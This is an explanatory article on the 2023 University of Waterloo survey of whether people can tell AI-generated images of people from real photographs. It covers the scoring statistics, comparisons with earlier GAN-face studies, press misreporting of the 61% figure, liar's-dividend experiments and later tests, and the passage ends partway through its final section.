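# "Seeing is No Longer Believing": the 2023 Waterloo study of whether people can tell AI-generated people from real ones

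## What was known about spotting AI-generated faces by 2022

"Seeing is No Longer Believing" is a 2023 paper by Andreea Pocol, Lesley Istead and three colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada. It is about deepfakes, which are media made or altered by AI to show a real or invented person in a way that passes for a recording. The team asked 260 people to sort 20 pictures of people into real and AI-generated, and 61% of the answers were right. In March 2024 the press reported the study as a sign that images can no longer be trusted.

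Whether 61% is a bad or surprising score depends on how people did in earlier tests. Researchers had run a handful of these, mostly with faces from one kind of image generator, but the Waterloo team used a different kind.

### How the two kinds of generator make a face

Most of the earlier tests used faces from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives either a generated picture or a real photograph and estimates the probability that it is real. Each round of training adjusts the discriminator to label both sorts correctly, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, this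 contest has an end point where the generated pictures follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator gives every picture a probability of one half. The proof doesn't guarantee this result for real networks, whose capacity is limited. After training, the generator alone makes a new face from each new list of random numbers. What it can make depends on the photographs used in training. For StyleGAN, a GAN from the chip company Nvidia, these were 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which software had aligned and cropped, according to *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2 therefore made pictures in which the face filled the frame and little else of the person was visible.

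A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a photograph, anything from a light grain to enough to hide the picture completely (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). The network predicts the noise in the result, and the program adjusts the network according to the size of its error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of what the network predicts, and repeats this until a clean image remains. Early versions needed a thousand steps or more. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, which saves a great deal of computing by running the process on a compressed version of the picture. Extra layers in the network let a written description guide the result.

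Researchers had generated pictures from text before DALL-E 2. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper behind that image generator, lists a series of earlier attempts, several of which used GANs. In 2022, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion made the technique available to the public, and the pictures were good. Anyone could now type a request for a woman in a yellow raincoat laughing at a bus stop and get a picture of her.

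Scores from the earlier tests on tightly cropped GAN faces could have been too low or too high as a guide to a picture like that. A whole figure has more places for a mistake to show. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) lists distorted hands and unreadable lettering among the common faults of text-to-image tools. But the face takes up less of the picture, so small flaws in it are harder to see, and a user who dislikes one result can ask for another until one is convincing.

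### How to score a real-or-fake test

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct. If half the pictures are real, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, called the chance level. An average of 61% means that 61% of judgments were correct, not that 61% of people can spot a generated picture. Someone who guesses on 20 pictures will get between 6 and 14 right about 96% of the time, so a single score of 12 is little evidence of skill. An average of 12 across several hundred people is very unlikely to come from guessing, though the result may not hold for other pictures.

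Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake people make more often. Suppose Ana and Ben each look at ten generated and ten real pictures. Ana is suspicious and labels eight of the generated pictures and six of the real ones as generated. Ben is more trusting and labels only four of the generated pictures and two of the real ones as generated. Ana gets 8 + 4 = 12 right and Ben gets 4 + 8 = 12, so both score 60%. But at these rates, Ben would believe most of the fake profiles on a dating site, and Ana would reject most of the genuine photographs if she worked on a newspaper's picture desk.

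Ana's hit rate, the share of generated pictures that she calls generated, is 80%, and Ben's is 40%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of real pictures that she wrongly calls generated, is 60%, and his is 20%. Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the picture, and it varies from person to person. Baker, Mondloch and colleagues studied a related task, deciding whether two photographs show the same face. They traced differences in people's errors to how alike the photographs had to look before each person called them the same face.

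To measure how well someone separates the two kinds of picture, whichever answer they favour, psychologists use a quantity called sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Ana's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, and Ben's is −0.25 − (−0.84) = 0.59. They are equally good at the task and differ only in bias. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, and a negative d′ means they label real pictures as AI-generated more often than they do AI-generated ones. Someone with no bias who gets 75% right has a d′ of about 1.35.

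Equal accuracy does not always mean equal sensitivity, though. A third person who labels three generated pictures and one real picture as generated also gets 12 right, but has a d′ of 0.76. Accuracy understates the sensitivity of people who strongly favor one answer. If a test's overall accuracy is the only result published, readers can't determine either sensitivity or this preference.

### Two tests with GAN faces

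*AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) reported the test that did most to suggest people cannot spot AI-generated faces at all. In it, 315 paid volunteers each judged 128 faces, one at a time, from a set of 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 real ones. *Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier abstract of the same experiment, describes how the researchers matched the faces. They chose generated faces that varied in gender, age and race. For each one, a neural network searched the Flickr collection for the most similar real faces, and the researchers picked a match by hand, leaving out photographs with busy backgrounds or other people in view. The volunteers had no time limit and did not know that half the faces they saw were real.

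The volunteers answered correctly 48.2% of the time and could not tell these AI-generated faces from real ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was −0.09, where zero means no ability to tell the two apart. They had almost no bias towards either answer, so bias was not hiding any real skill.

Nightingale and Farid then tried training. They taught 219 new people about common flaws in generated faces and told them after every picture whether they had been right. Accuracy came to 59.0%. (The "more trustworthy" of the title comes from a separate experiment, in which 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness and, as Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports, gave the generated ones 7.7% higher marks on average.)

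Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, gave good reasons to be careful about attributing the rise from 48% to 59% to training. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, so the groups may have differed from the start. The trained group received lessons and feedback together, so their effects can't be separated. Bray and colleagues also objected that Nightingale and Farid had excluded generated faces with obvious flaws, and then trained people to look for flaws.

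Choosing pictures that way can be defended, since a fraudster can also discard the bad ones. Bray and colleagues replied that someone running thousands of fake accounts at once won't bother, and at the time a public website was generating a new StyleGAN2 face every two seconds that anyone could take. Both kinds of fraud exist. The 48.2% is best read as a score for clean StyleGAN2 faces beside closely matched photographs, rather than for the generator's ordinary output.

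Bray and colleagues used this ordinary output in their own test, published in December 2022. They drew 50 StyleGAN2 faces and 50 Flickr portraits at random, without screening them, and showed each of 280 people 20 pictures from this pool of 100. The volunteers, mostly young Europeans recruited online, could earn a bonus of half their pay by finishing in the top half. Bray and colleagues assigned them at random to four groups. The control group got no help, and ranked greeting messages so that its session resembled the others. A "familiarisation" group first looked through 20 labelled deepfakes. An "advice" group read a list of ten tell-tale signs, such as earrings that don't match or colours that bleed in from the background. The last group read the same list and saw a reminder of it under every picture.

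| Group in Bray and colleagues' test | People | All pictures correct | Real pictures correct | Generated pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72 | 59.7% | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| Familiarisation | 65 | 60.5% | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| Advice | 82 | 64.2% | 65.8% | 62.3% |
| Advice with reminders | 61 | 64.3% | 60.5% | 69.1% |
| Everyone | 280 | 62.2% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

Every group did only slightly better than chance, and the differences in overall accuracy between the groups were small enough to be luck. Bray and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect a moderate benefit from the help, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a small one.

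The two right-hand columns are more informative. People without help (the control group) leaned towards "real", calling 8.4 of their 20 pictures generated when on average 10 were. People with advice and reminders called 10.9 generated. Compared with the control group, they did 17 percentage points better on the generated pictures but 8 points worse on the real ones, which cancelled nearly half of the gain. The group averages give a d′ of about 0.52 for the control group and 0.76 for the group with reminders, which hints at some real improvement. But when Bray and colleagues calculated d′ for each person, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. A later experiment with 184 people, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, found the same trade-off between spotting generated faces and recognising real ones.

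Some tell-tale signs were more reliable than others. When people pointed to mismatched earrings, they were correct about eight times for every false alarm. They pointed most often to accessories that made no sense, but were wrong almost as often as they were right when they did.

The volunteers rated their confidence on a nine-point scale and averaged 6.8, but the more confident among them were no more accurate than the rest. The control group also did not do noticeably better on the pictures they felt sure about. In the groups that had help, confidence about a picture was weakly linked to accuracy. Haste doesn't explain the poor scores, because people spent an average of 78 seconds on each picture.

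Accuracy varied widely by picture, from 30% for the hardest to 85% for the easiest. For one picture in five, most answers were wrong.

### What this implied for the Waterloo test

At the start of 2023, a reader of both papers would have expected untrained people to score between 48% and 60% on GAN faces. Results from other tests fall within or close to that range. In *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (2021), people who saw a real and a generated face together did no better than chance. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies in *Is this real?* and found some results at chance and others between 60% and 65%. How researchers chose their pictures probably explains a good part of the spread, though the tests also differed in other ways.

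The forecast is less precise for whole people generated by Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. If the new tools drew people as well as StyleGAN2 drew faces, a score in the fifties or low sixties was likely. Bad hands and odd clothing would raise it. The closest precedent is the control group in Bray and colleagues' test, who also had no training and judged 20 pictures each. Their results suggest that participants would lean towards answering "real" and score better on photographs than on generated pictures.

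It also suggests that the score would depend heavily on which 20 pictures the Waterloo team picked. Bray and colleagues collected judgments on 100 pictures. In a test with only 20, replacing two pictures that 85% of people get right with two that only 30% get right lowers the average by 5.5 points, half the distance between 61% and the 50% expected from guessing.

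## How the Waterloo study was done and what it found

Five computer scientists carried out the Waterloo study. When the University of Waterloo publicised the work, the lead author, Andreea Pocol, was a PhD candidate at its Cheriton School of Computer Science. Sherman Siu, Sabrina Mokhtari and Sara Kodeiri were master's candidates at the school, and Lesley Istead was an adjunct assistant professor there and an assistant professor at Carleton University.

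The team started the study in late 2022. Its paper was one of 149 accepted from 385 submissions for *Advances in Computer Graphics* (2024), the proceedings of Computer Graphics International 2023. The conference ran in Shanghai from 28 August to 1 September 2023, and its organisers hoped to offer online participation too, according to the Computer Graphics Society's *CGI’23 Computer Graphics International* (2023). The paper came out at the end of December 2023 in a volume with a 2024 copyright date, so other researchers cite it under either year. The University of Waterloo's computer science school announced it on 7 March 2024 in *Cheriton researchers find that survey participants duped by AI-generated images* (2024).

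### Three parts in fourteen pages

*Seeing is No Longer Believing* (Pocol, Istead and colleagues, 2023) is 14 pages long and contains a background study, an analysis of the research literature on deepfakes, and the survey that made the news.

The background study covers the technology and its effects on society. Its sources range from a 1997 method for making a filmed speaker's mouth match a new soundtrack to the papers behind Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, and include face-swapping programs and deepfake detection software. For the second part, the team used bibliometric data (records of who published what and where) to chart the growth of deepfake tools and papers and identify the main authors, institutions and publications in the field.

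Only the survey measured how well people can tell AI-generated people from real ones, and a single survey can't show a decline. That would take comparable tests from at least two dates. The growth in publications shows only that research activity increased. Yet the team concludes in the abstract, from all three parts of the study, that humans are "falling behind in the race to keep up with AI".

*Seeing is No Longer Believing* cites 30 works, but it omits the tests of GAN faces by Nightingale and Farid and by Bray and colleagues. The team expected people to get 85% right, much more than either test would have suggested.

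### The survey, step by step

Most of the public detail about the survey comes from the University of Waterloo's press release, *Can you tell AI-generated people from real ones?* The team collected ten photographs of real people through Google searches and ten pictures of people from Stable Diffusion or DALL-E (DALL-E 2, according to a paper by Högemann and colleagues that summarises the study). They showed the 20 pictures, without labels, to 260 people, who had to answer "real" or "AI-generated" for each one and explain their choice. Participants could look for as long as they liked.

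The team then analysed the explanations with text mining and keyword extraction, which pick out the most important words in a large body of writing. Pocol described this in an article for The Conversation, which the South African technology site Stuff republished in 2025. In the article, Pocol gives the number of participants as "nearly 300" rather than 260. Pocol probably rounded up, and 40 more people would barely change the calculations below.

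The publisher charges for the full chapter, and the free accounts of the study don't cover how the team recruited participants or chose pictures. The footnotes are free to read, and one links to a questionnaire on Google Forms, so the team probably ran the survey there. Another links to a Reddit discussion about realistic portraits made with Stable Diffusion. The team may have taken pictures from that thread, borrowed its technique, or merely cited it as an example.

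### The results

Participants gave the right answer 61% of the time. Högemann and colleagues report that participants correctly identified an average of 68.5% of the ten real pictures and 52.6% of the ten generated ones.

Participants had some ability to tell generated pictures from photographs, although they correctly identified just over half (52.6%) of the generated ones. They also called 31.5% of the photographs generated, and 42% of all the pictures. If they had been guessing at that overall rate, they would have called 42% of each kind generated.

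Those two figures are the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, and they give the sensitivity:

d′ = z(0.526) − z(0.315) = 0.07 − (−0.48) = 0.55

This is an estimate from group averages. If some participants were much more suspicious than others, the typical person's d′ would be somewhat higher.

Participants were also biased towards answering "real". On average, they called 8.4 of the 20 pictures generated, when 10 were. This bias barely lowered their overall score. People equally able to tell the two kinds of picture apart, but without the bias, would also have got about 61% right, with their errors spread evenly over both kinds.

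The results are very close to those of the control group in Bray and colleagues' test, although that group judged StyleGAN2 faces and Flickr portraits.

| | Waterloo survey | Control group of Bray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 260 | 72 |
| All pictures correct | 61% | 59.7% |
| Real pictures correct | 68.5% | 68.4% |
| Generated pictures correct | 52.6% | 51.8% |
| Pictures called generated, out of 20 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
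| d′ | 0.55 | 0.52 |

A match this close is partly luck, because scores depend heavily on the choice of pictures. But the comparison gives no evidence that the new text-to-image tools were much better or worse than StyleGAN2 at fooling people.

The team had expected participants to classify 85% of the pictures correctly, or 17 out of 20. People with no bias toward either answer would need a sensitivity (d′) of 2.07 to reach that score, nearly four times the survey's result. The freely available accounts of the study don't include the basis for the 85% figure. It may have seemed reasonable to people who knew how often image generators in 2022 got hands wrong.

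The survey, as Waterloo describes it, offers little support for Pocol's statement to the university that people are worse at this than they think. Participants labeled each picture and gave a reason, and the 85% forecast came from the researchers, not the participants. To show overconfidence, the team would have had to ask people how sure they were or how well they expected to do.

Högemann and colleagues also report that the study found no statistically significant differences between genders or age groups. How large a difference this rules out depends on the size of the groups. With 20 pictures, luck alone makes individual scores vary with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the survey had 130 men and 130 women, it would probably have detected a true gap of four points. If it had only 20 people over 60, the true gap between them and everyone else would have had to be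 about seven points to have the same chance of being detected.

### What people looked at

Participants mentioned the eyes most often when explaining why a picture looked generated. According to Pocol's article, the generators also had trouble rendering teeth, ears and hair. The university's press release lists fingers, teeth and eyes as details people checked.

Keyword counts like these don't show whether the things people wrote about helped them judge correctly. Someone may write "the eyes look wrong" about a real photograph, and the university notes that participants' assessments weren't always correct. To find out which signs work, researchers have to compare each reason with the right answer, as Bray and colleagues did. The free accounts of the Waterloo study contain no such comparison.

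The written reasons may also not explain the decisions, because a person may reject a picture that feels off and only then look for a detail to write down. Eyes are an easy choice, since people look at them anyway and nearly every portrait shows them, while hands are often outside the frame. How often participants named each feature therefore depends partly on how often the pictures showed it.

### Why 20 pictures is a small number

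The 260 participants made 5,200 judgments between them. If each were an independent trial, like the toss of a coin, the 95% margin of error on the overall score would be:

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 5,200) = 0.013, or 1.3 points

This is roughly how far the score might move if the team gave the same 20 pictures to another 260 people. Most readers want to know more broadly how well people can tell generated pictures from photographs. The judgments are far from independent for that question, because a generated picture that fools one participant will probably fool many of the others. The 260 answers about it therefore mostly provide information about that one picture. Högemann and colleagues found enough of this clustering in their own data to use a statistical model with a separate difficulty for each picture.

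The margin for pictures in general depends on how much accuracy varies from one picture to the next. The free accounts don't give this figure for the Waterloo survey. Assume, for the sake of the calculation, that it has a standard deviation of 18 points, and that everyone saw the same 20 pictures, as the university's description implies. The margin is then:

1.96 × 18 / √20 = 7.9 points

So the score for pictures in general could plausibly be between 53% and 69%. On this assumption, the 5,200 judgments carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Using four times as many pictures would halve the margin of error, while even ten times as many participants would barely change it.

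The assumed standard deviation of 18 points may be too high. In the test by Bray and colleagues, accuracy on 100 pictures ranged from 30% to 85%. That range fits a standard deviation of about 11 points, which would give a margin of 5 points. The range was wider in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), from 32% to 99% on generated pictures and from 28% to 92% on real ones. With either margin, the score stays above the 50% expected from guessing and far below the 85% the team expected.

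The tendency to answer "real" is less certain, because it rests on a gap of 16 points between ten photographs and ten generated pictures. With a standard deviation of 18 points, the margin of error on that gap is also about 16 points, so a different set of 20 pictures could have produced almost no gap, or one twice as wide. The control group of Bray and colleagues showed the same tendency with different pictures, which is better evidence for it.

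### Which way the design could push the score

The margins above treat the 20 pictures as a random draw from some larger collection, but someone at Waterloo chose them, and no formula corrects for that. If the team kept the most convincing results from each generator, the test was harder than one using a random sample. The Reddit link makes this plausible, because people tend to share their most realistic portraits. The test would have been easier if the team deliberately included some pictures with mangled fingers. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, shows how hard a selected set can be. People sorted 20 pictures at a time from a collection of 120 difficult cases and averaged 54%. That low score can't be attributed to selection alone, since the generated pictures came from a different tool, Midjourney, and people spent only 7.3 seconds on each answer.

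The choice of real photographs could have made the test easier or harder. Nightingale and Farid matched every generated face with a similar real one, but a Google search for pictures of people brings up news photographs, publicity shots and stock images, which differ in style. If the real photographs in the Waterloo study mostly looked like news pictures and the generated images like studio portraits, participants could have told them apart by style without noticing any flaw. A heavily retouched publicity shot, however, looks artificial and would have lowered their scores.

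Some participants may have recognised a face or remembered seeing the photograph before. Swansea University (2025) reported that knowing what a person looks like gave only limited help in telling real photographs from generated ones. But the generated pictures in that research also showed celebrities, so a famous face didn't show that a picture was real. If all the generated people in the Waterloo survey were invented, anyone who recognised an actor would have known that the picture was real. This would have raised the score on real pictures, and could explain part of the gap that looks like a bias towards answering "real".

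It is also unclear how well the participants represent the public. A survey that spreads through a computer science department will reach many people who have used image generators, and they may do better than most people. People who volunteer because they enjoy this sort of puzzle may also do better.

The survey made the task easier than it is in daily life. Participants knew that some of the pictures were generated, could give them their full attention, and had to give a reason for each answer, which probably made them look more closely at the details. Pocol pointed out that people scrolling through a feed won't notice these. Viewing time does seem to matter. *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*, from Kellogg Insight, describes later research in which accuracy varied with how long people looked at a picture. People who are scrolling may therefore recognize fewer generated pictures than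 the 52.6% that participants did. They would probably do better than participants on photographs, because someone who isn't looking for fakes has little reason to doubt a real picture.

The 61% accuracy applies to an even mix of real and generated pictures, and a different mix would change it. If people judged a feed of 1,000 pictures, 50 of them generated, exactly as the Waterloo participants did, they would catch 26 of the 50 generated pictures and wrongly suspect 299 of the 950 photographs. Their accuracy would rise to 68%, because they are better at recognizing photographs and the feed has more of them, but only 8% of the pictures they suspected would be generated. In reality, people who rarely met a generated picture would probably become less suspicious and miss more of them. The separate rates for real and generated pictures are more useful than the 61% for thinking about other mixes.

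The even mix was still a sensible choice for an experiment because it gave the team as much information about photographs as about generated pictures. The survey was also a good test of the new tools. It used pictures from two generators that anyone could use and photographs of the sort that anyone might come across online, whereas most earlier researchers had used cropped faces from a single GAN. With 260 participants, the score for these particular pictures is precise.

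The pictures date from 2022, however, and the university noted in its press release that generated images had become more realistic since the study began. In the 2025 article, Pocol wrote that accuracy was probably "much lower today" and that the old telltale signs were no longer reliable. Better generators would lower accuracy, but viewers had also seen many more generated pictures by then, which could raise it. The Waterloo survey had only one round of answers, so it can't show which effect was larger.

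## How the press reported the study in 2024 and 2025

The University of Waterloo described the result in two conflicting ways in its March 2024 press release. In the subheading, it wrote that AI-generated images had duped participants "nearly 40 per cent of the time". In the text, it wrote that only 61% "of participants" could tell generated people from real ones. Much of the press coverage repeated the second version, which is wrong because 61% was the share of correct answers.

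Even the subheading is slightly inaccurate. Participants got 39% of their answers wrong, but that figure includes real photographs they called generated. Based on the rates that Högemann and colleagues report, participants mistook generated pictures for real ones 47% of the time.

### From 61% of answers to 61% of people

Science-news sites mostly reprinted the press release. SciTechDaily kept the sentence about 61% of participants almost unchanged. *Real Person or Deepfake?*, in Neuroscience News, gave the figure as 61% "of participants" in its summary and 61% "of the time" in its list of key facts. Earth.com's *Which face is real?* set 61% of participants against an expected "accuracy rate" of 85%, so it compared a share of people with a share of answers.

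A week after the university's announcement, the photography site PetaPixel reported the share of people who can't tell rather than the share who can. Its headline, *40% of People Can’t Tell if a Face is AI Generated* (2024), extends the result from 260 participants to people in general.

PetaPixel also reported that the study was behind a paywall. The free abstract doesn't include a score, so a reporter who didn't buy the chapter could rely only on the release, and would have had to notice that its subheading and text were inconsistent.

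PetaPixel made a similar mistake in July 2025. Microsoft had reported in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* that more than 12,500 people judged real and generated images about 287,000 times in an online quiz and were right 62% of the time. PetaPixel's headline, *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), again presented a share of answers as a share of people. It also lowered the number, probably because Microsoft had described the result as only slightly better than flipping a coin.

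In March 2025, Pocol correctly described 61% as the participants' average accuracy in an article for The Conversation that Stuff and the music site HipHopCanada republished. The separate rates for real and generated pictures average 60.6%, which is consistent with this.

### How much the two readings differ

Suppose that 61% of people really could tell the difference every time and the other 39% guessed. Their overall accuracy would be:

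0.61 × 100% + 0.39 × 50% = 80.5%

That is close to the 85% the team had hoped for. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, the actual score would mean that only 22% of people could do the task.

People don't divide neatly into those two groups, and counting those who "can tell" requires a pass mark, which the university's release doesn't give. Suppose instead that every participant had a 61% chance of being right about any picture. About 78% of them would then get more than half of the 20 pictures right. About 15% would get at least 15 right, a score that someone guessing reaches only 2% of the time. Only 2% would reach 17, the score the team expected. The same average could therefore lead to very different headlines, depending on the pass mark.

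PetaPixel's version makes people look better at the task than they were, even though it sounds alarming. A reader could conclude that 60% of people can spot a generated face, and might assume they were in that majority, when the average participant did only a little better than random guessing.

### Pocol's claims about the result

Pocol told the university that people overrate their skill and that people who are scrolling quickly miss the telltale details. As far as the freely available accounts show, the survey tested neither claim. The first may still be true, since ANU Reporter's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes a later test of 125 people that looked at confidence.

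Pocol guessed in the 2025 article that accuracy had fallen since the survey, and later work gives this some support. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that American adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

Pocol also forecast that people might eventually struggle "no matter how trained they will be", but the Waterloo team did not train any participants. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports on an experiment in which some people reached nearly perfect accuracy on AI-generated faces after training.

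Based on this forecast, Pocol recommended that researchers develop tools to identify generated pictures. Low human accuracy is a reason to want such tools, but the survey didn't compare people with software, so it doesn't show that the tools would do better. Pocol was more cautious about software in the 2025 article, writing that detection programs may fail on blurry surveillance footage or on people in poor light because developers usually train them on high-resolution images.

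### The case for a loss of trust

The 2025 article ends by predicting that "seeing will never be believing again". The survey is weak evidence for this, because it measured whether people could tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, not whether they trusted pictures. A person's skill at the task does not determine how much they trust photographs. A single survey also cannot show that trust was falling. If anything, the answers suggest that people were still fairly trusting, since participants called 58% of the pictures real even though they knew some were fake.

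What the result implies supports the wider reading better than what participants felt. In the survey, people accepted 68.5% of the photographs as real and 47.4% of the generated pictures. With an even mix of the two, a picture that a participant called real had a 59% chance of being real, compared with 50% before looking. If looking adds only nine percentage points, a sensible person should give little weight to a picture's looking real, whether or not most people have realised this yet.

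This argument is sound for a picture with no known history, but most pictures have one. A reader who sees a photograph in a newspaper knows who published it, can often find coverage of the same event in other papers, and can reasonably assume that most of the paper's photographs are genuine.

Pocol's strongest point is that fakes, besides persuading people of something false, give a guilty person "plausible deniability", a way to dismiss true evidence as generated. Such a denial can work without a fake, as long as the audience knows that convincing fakes exist and can't rule one out by looking. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* mentions a politician who publicly claimed that an authentic photograph of an opponent was AI-generated.

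Ordinary users also have doubts. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) describes Facebook users arguing over whether a photograph was real, with some unable to decide and asking where it came from. Interviewed by De Vos (2026) for *The rise of AI suspicion*, the computer scientist Jaron Mink discusses a study of more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from two Reddit communities where people try to work out whether something is AI-generated. In Russell's *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (2026), Cuihua Shen, who studies misinformation at the University of California, Davis, argues that constant doubt has downsides even when it is justified. She thinks that believing one's eyes used to save people effort, and that scepticism now puts the burden of a systemic problem on individuals.

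These are good reasons to take the worry seriously, but people who post in a forum about AI fakes are unusually suspicious, so their posts can't show how far doubt has spread.

### Do people now suspect real pictures?

*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* reported the opposite of Waterloo's pattern. In its experiment, 1,800 people judged political images from a pool of 40 that had circulated on social media, half of them authentic. They judged 59% of the images to be AI-generated. They were right about 82% of the AI-generated images but only 64% of the authentic ones, and they often rejected authentic images that conflicted with their party loyalties.

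The difference between this result and Waterloo's doesn't establish that people have become more suspicious since 2022, because the two tests used different pictures and political images invite suspicion. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of picture at both dates.

Asking people how suspicious they are doesn't settle it either. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which one group judged pictures of everyday life and another judged more unusual scenes. Half of the pictures were generated. Afterwards, the researchers asked what people tended to answer when they couldn't decide. In the everyday group, 70% said "AI-generated", as did 89% of the other group, and the researchers saw this as a crisis of trust. Yet both groups had called most of the pictures real. Each got about 80% of the real pictures right, but the everyday group recognised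 only 58% of the generated ones and the other group 40%. Overall, they had called 39% and 30% of the pictures generated.

### What a failed quiz does to trust

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the claim that people who discover they can't spot fakes stop trusting the news. The researchers worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, nearly all subscribers, were randomly assigned one of two short quizzes. In the first, readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify which were AI-generated. In the second, they had to name the countries the pictures came from.

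Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Afterwards, they were more worried about disinformation than the other group by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news outlets and social media platforms fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, though Campante and colleagues (2025) put the fall at 0.1 in an earlier version. Trust in the newspaper itself fell by about 0.02 points from 2.9 out of 3.

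Readers who took the AI quiz also made 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper than the other group over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an outlet that can check what is true becomes more valuable as checking gets harder, even if people trust everything slightly less.

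The effect on attitudes may not last. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no difference in concern or trust. Most of the participants were also loyal readers of a serious newspaper and had a trusted source to turn to. People without one might react to the same quiz by giving up on news.

Trust can also suffer when people wrongly decide that a real photograph is fake. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched image from DALL-E, with or without a label giving the source. Without labels, 47.2% of people who saw the real photograph said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% for the DALL-E image. Adding the photographer's credit lowered the figure for the real photograph only slightly, to 42.9%.

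People who thought the image was AI-generated rated the outlet as less accurate and trustworthy, and were less likely to ask for its newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues see this as a penalty for apparent AI use. But distrust could partly explain the belief, since a reader who already distrusts an outlet may be quicker to call its photograph fake. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers randomized the images people saw, not their beliefs about them. Whichever image and label they saw, between 36.5% and 39.3% of participants asked for the newsletter.

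### Can a politician deny a real recording?

The "liar's dividend" is the benefit of falsely dismissing true evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, a comparison group saw no reply.

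Lying about written stories raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations with the first version of the lie and 0.21 with the second. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The lie mostly failed against video. Three of the four comparisons showed no benefit, and the fourth, in November 2022, showed a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for blaming opponents. Calling a story fake did not lower trust in the media compared with saying nothing.

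The dividend may also have little to do with deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues compared claims of misinformation with plain denials, which politicians have always been able to make, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the experiments didn't include still photographs, and the last of them took place just as image generators were reaching the public.

A later experiment found that denial can work against video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants saw a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either the politician's false claim that the clip was a deepfake or the politician's apology. On a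 seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied and about 3.0 when they apologised. People who read the lie also thought it more likely that someone had manipulated the video. Trust in the media was about the same in both groups.

The belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the liars' advantage. Much of the rest may have come from the apology, which confirmed that the politician had been drunk at work. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the clip without a reply, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. Schiff and colleagues did have such a group, and they found that when the evidence was a video, the same kind of deepfake claim helped the politician no more than saying nothing.

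## What tests from 2024 to 2026 found

Average scores in the tests published since the Waterloo survey range from just under 50% to 85%. They don't fall steadily over time. The highest score and one of the lowest both come from tests of image generators that were current in 2025.

### The main results

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 people in North America on images, sound and video. The 663 who judged images each saw 96, half of them generated, and on average got 49.4% right overall and 46.6% right on the 48 pictures of faces. Participants had to use a computer and scrolled through the pictures as they would a news feed, with reminders to keep to their normal browsing speed. Although the paper came out after the Waterloo study, its pictures are no newer. The generated faces came from GANs, and all the generated material dated from before 2023.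 The 46.6% is therefore comparable with the 48.2% that Nightingale and Farid reported in 2022, and isn't evidence that accuracy has fallen since then.

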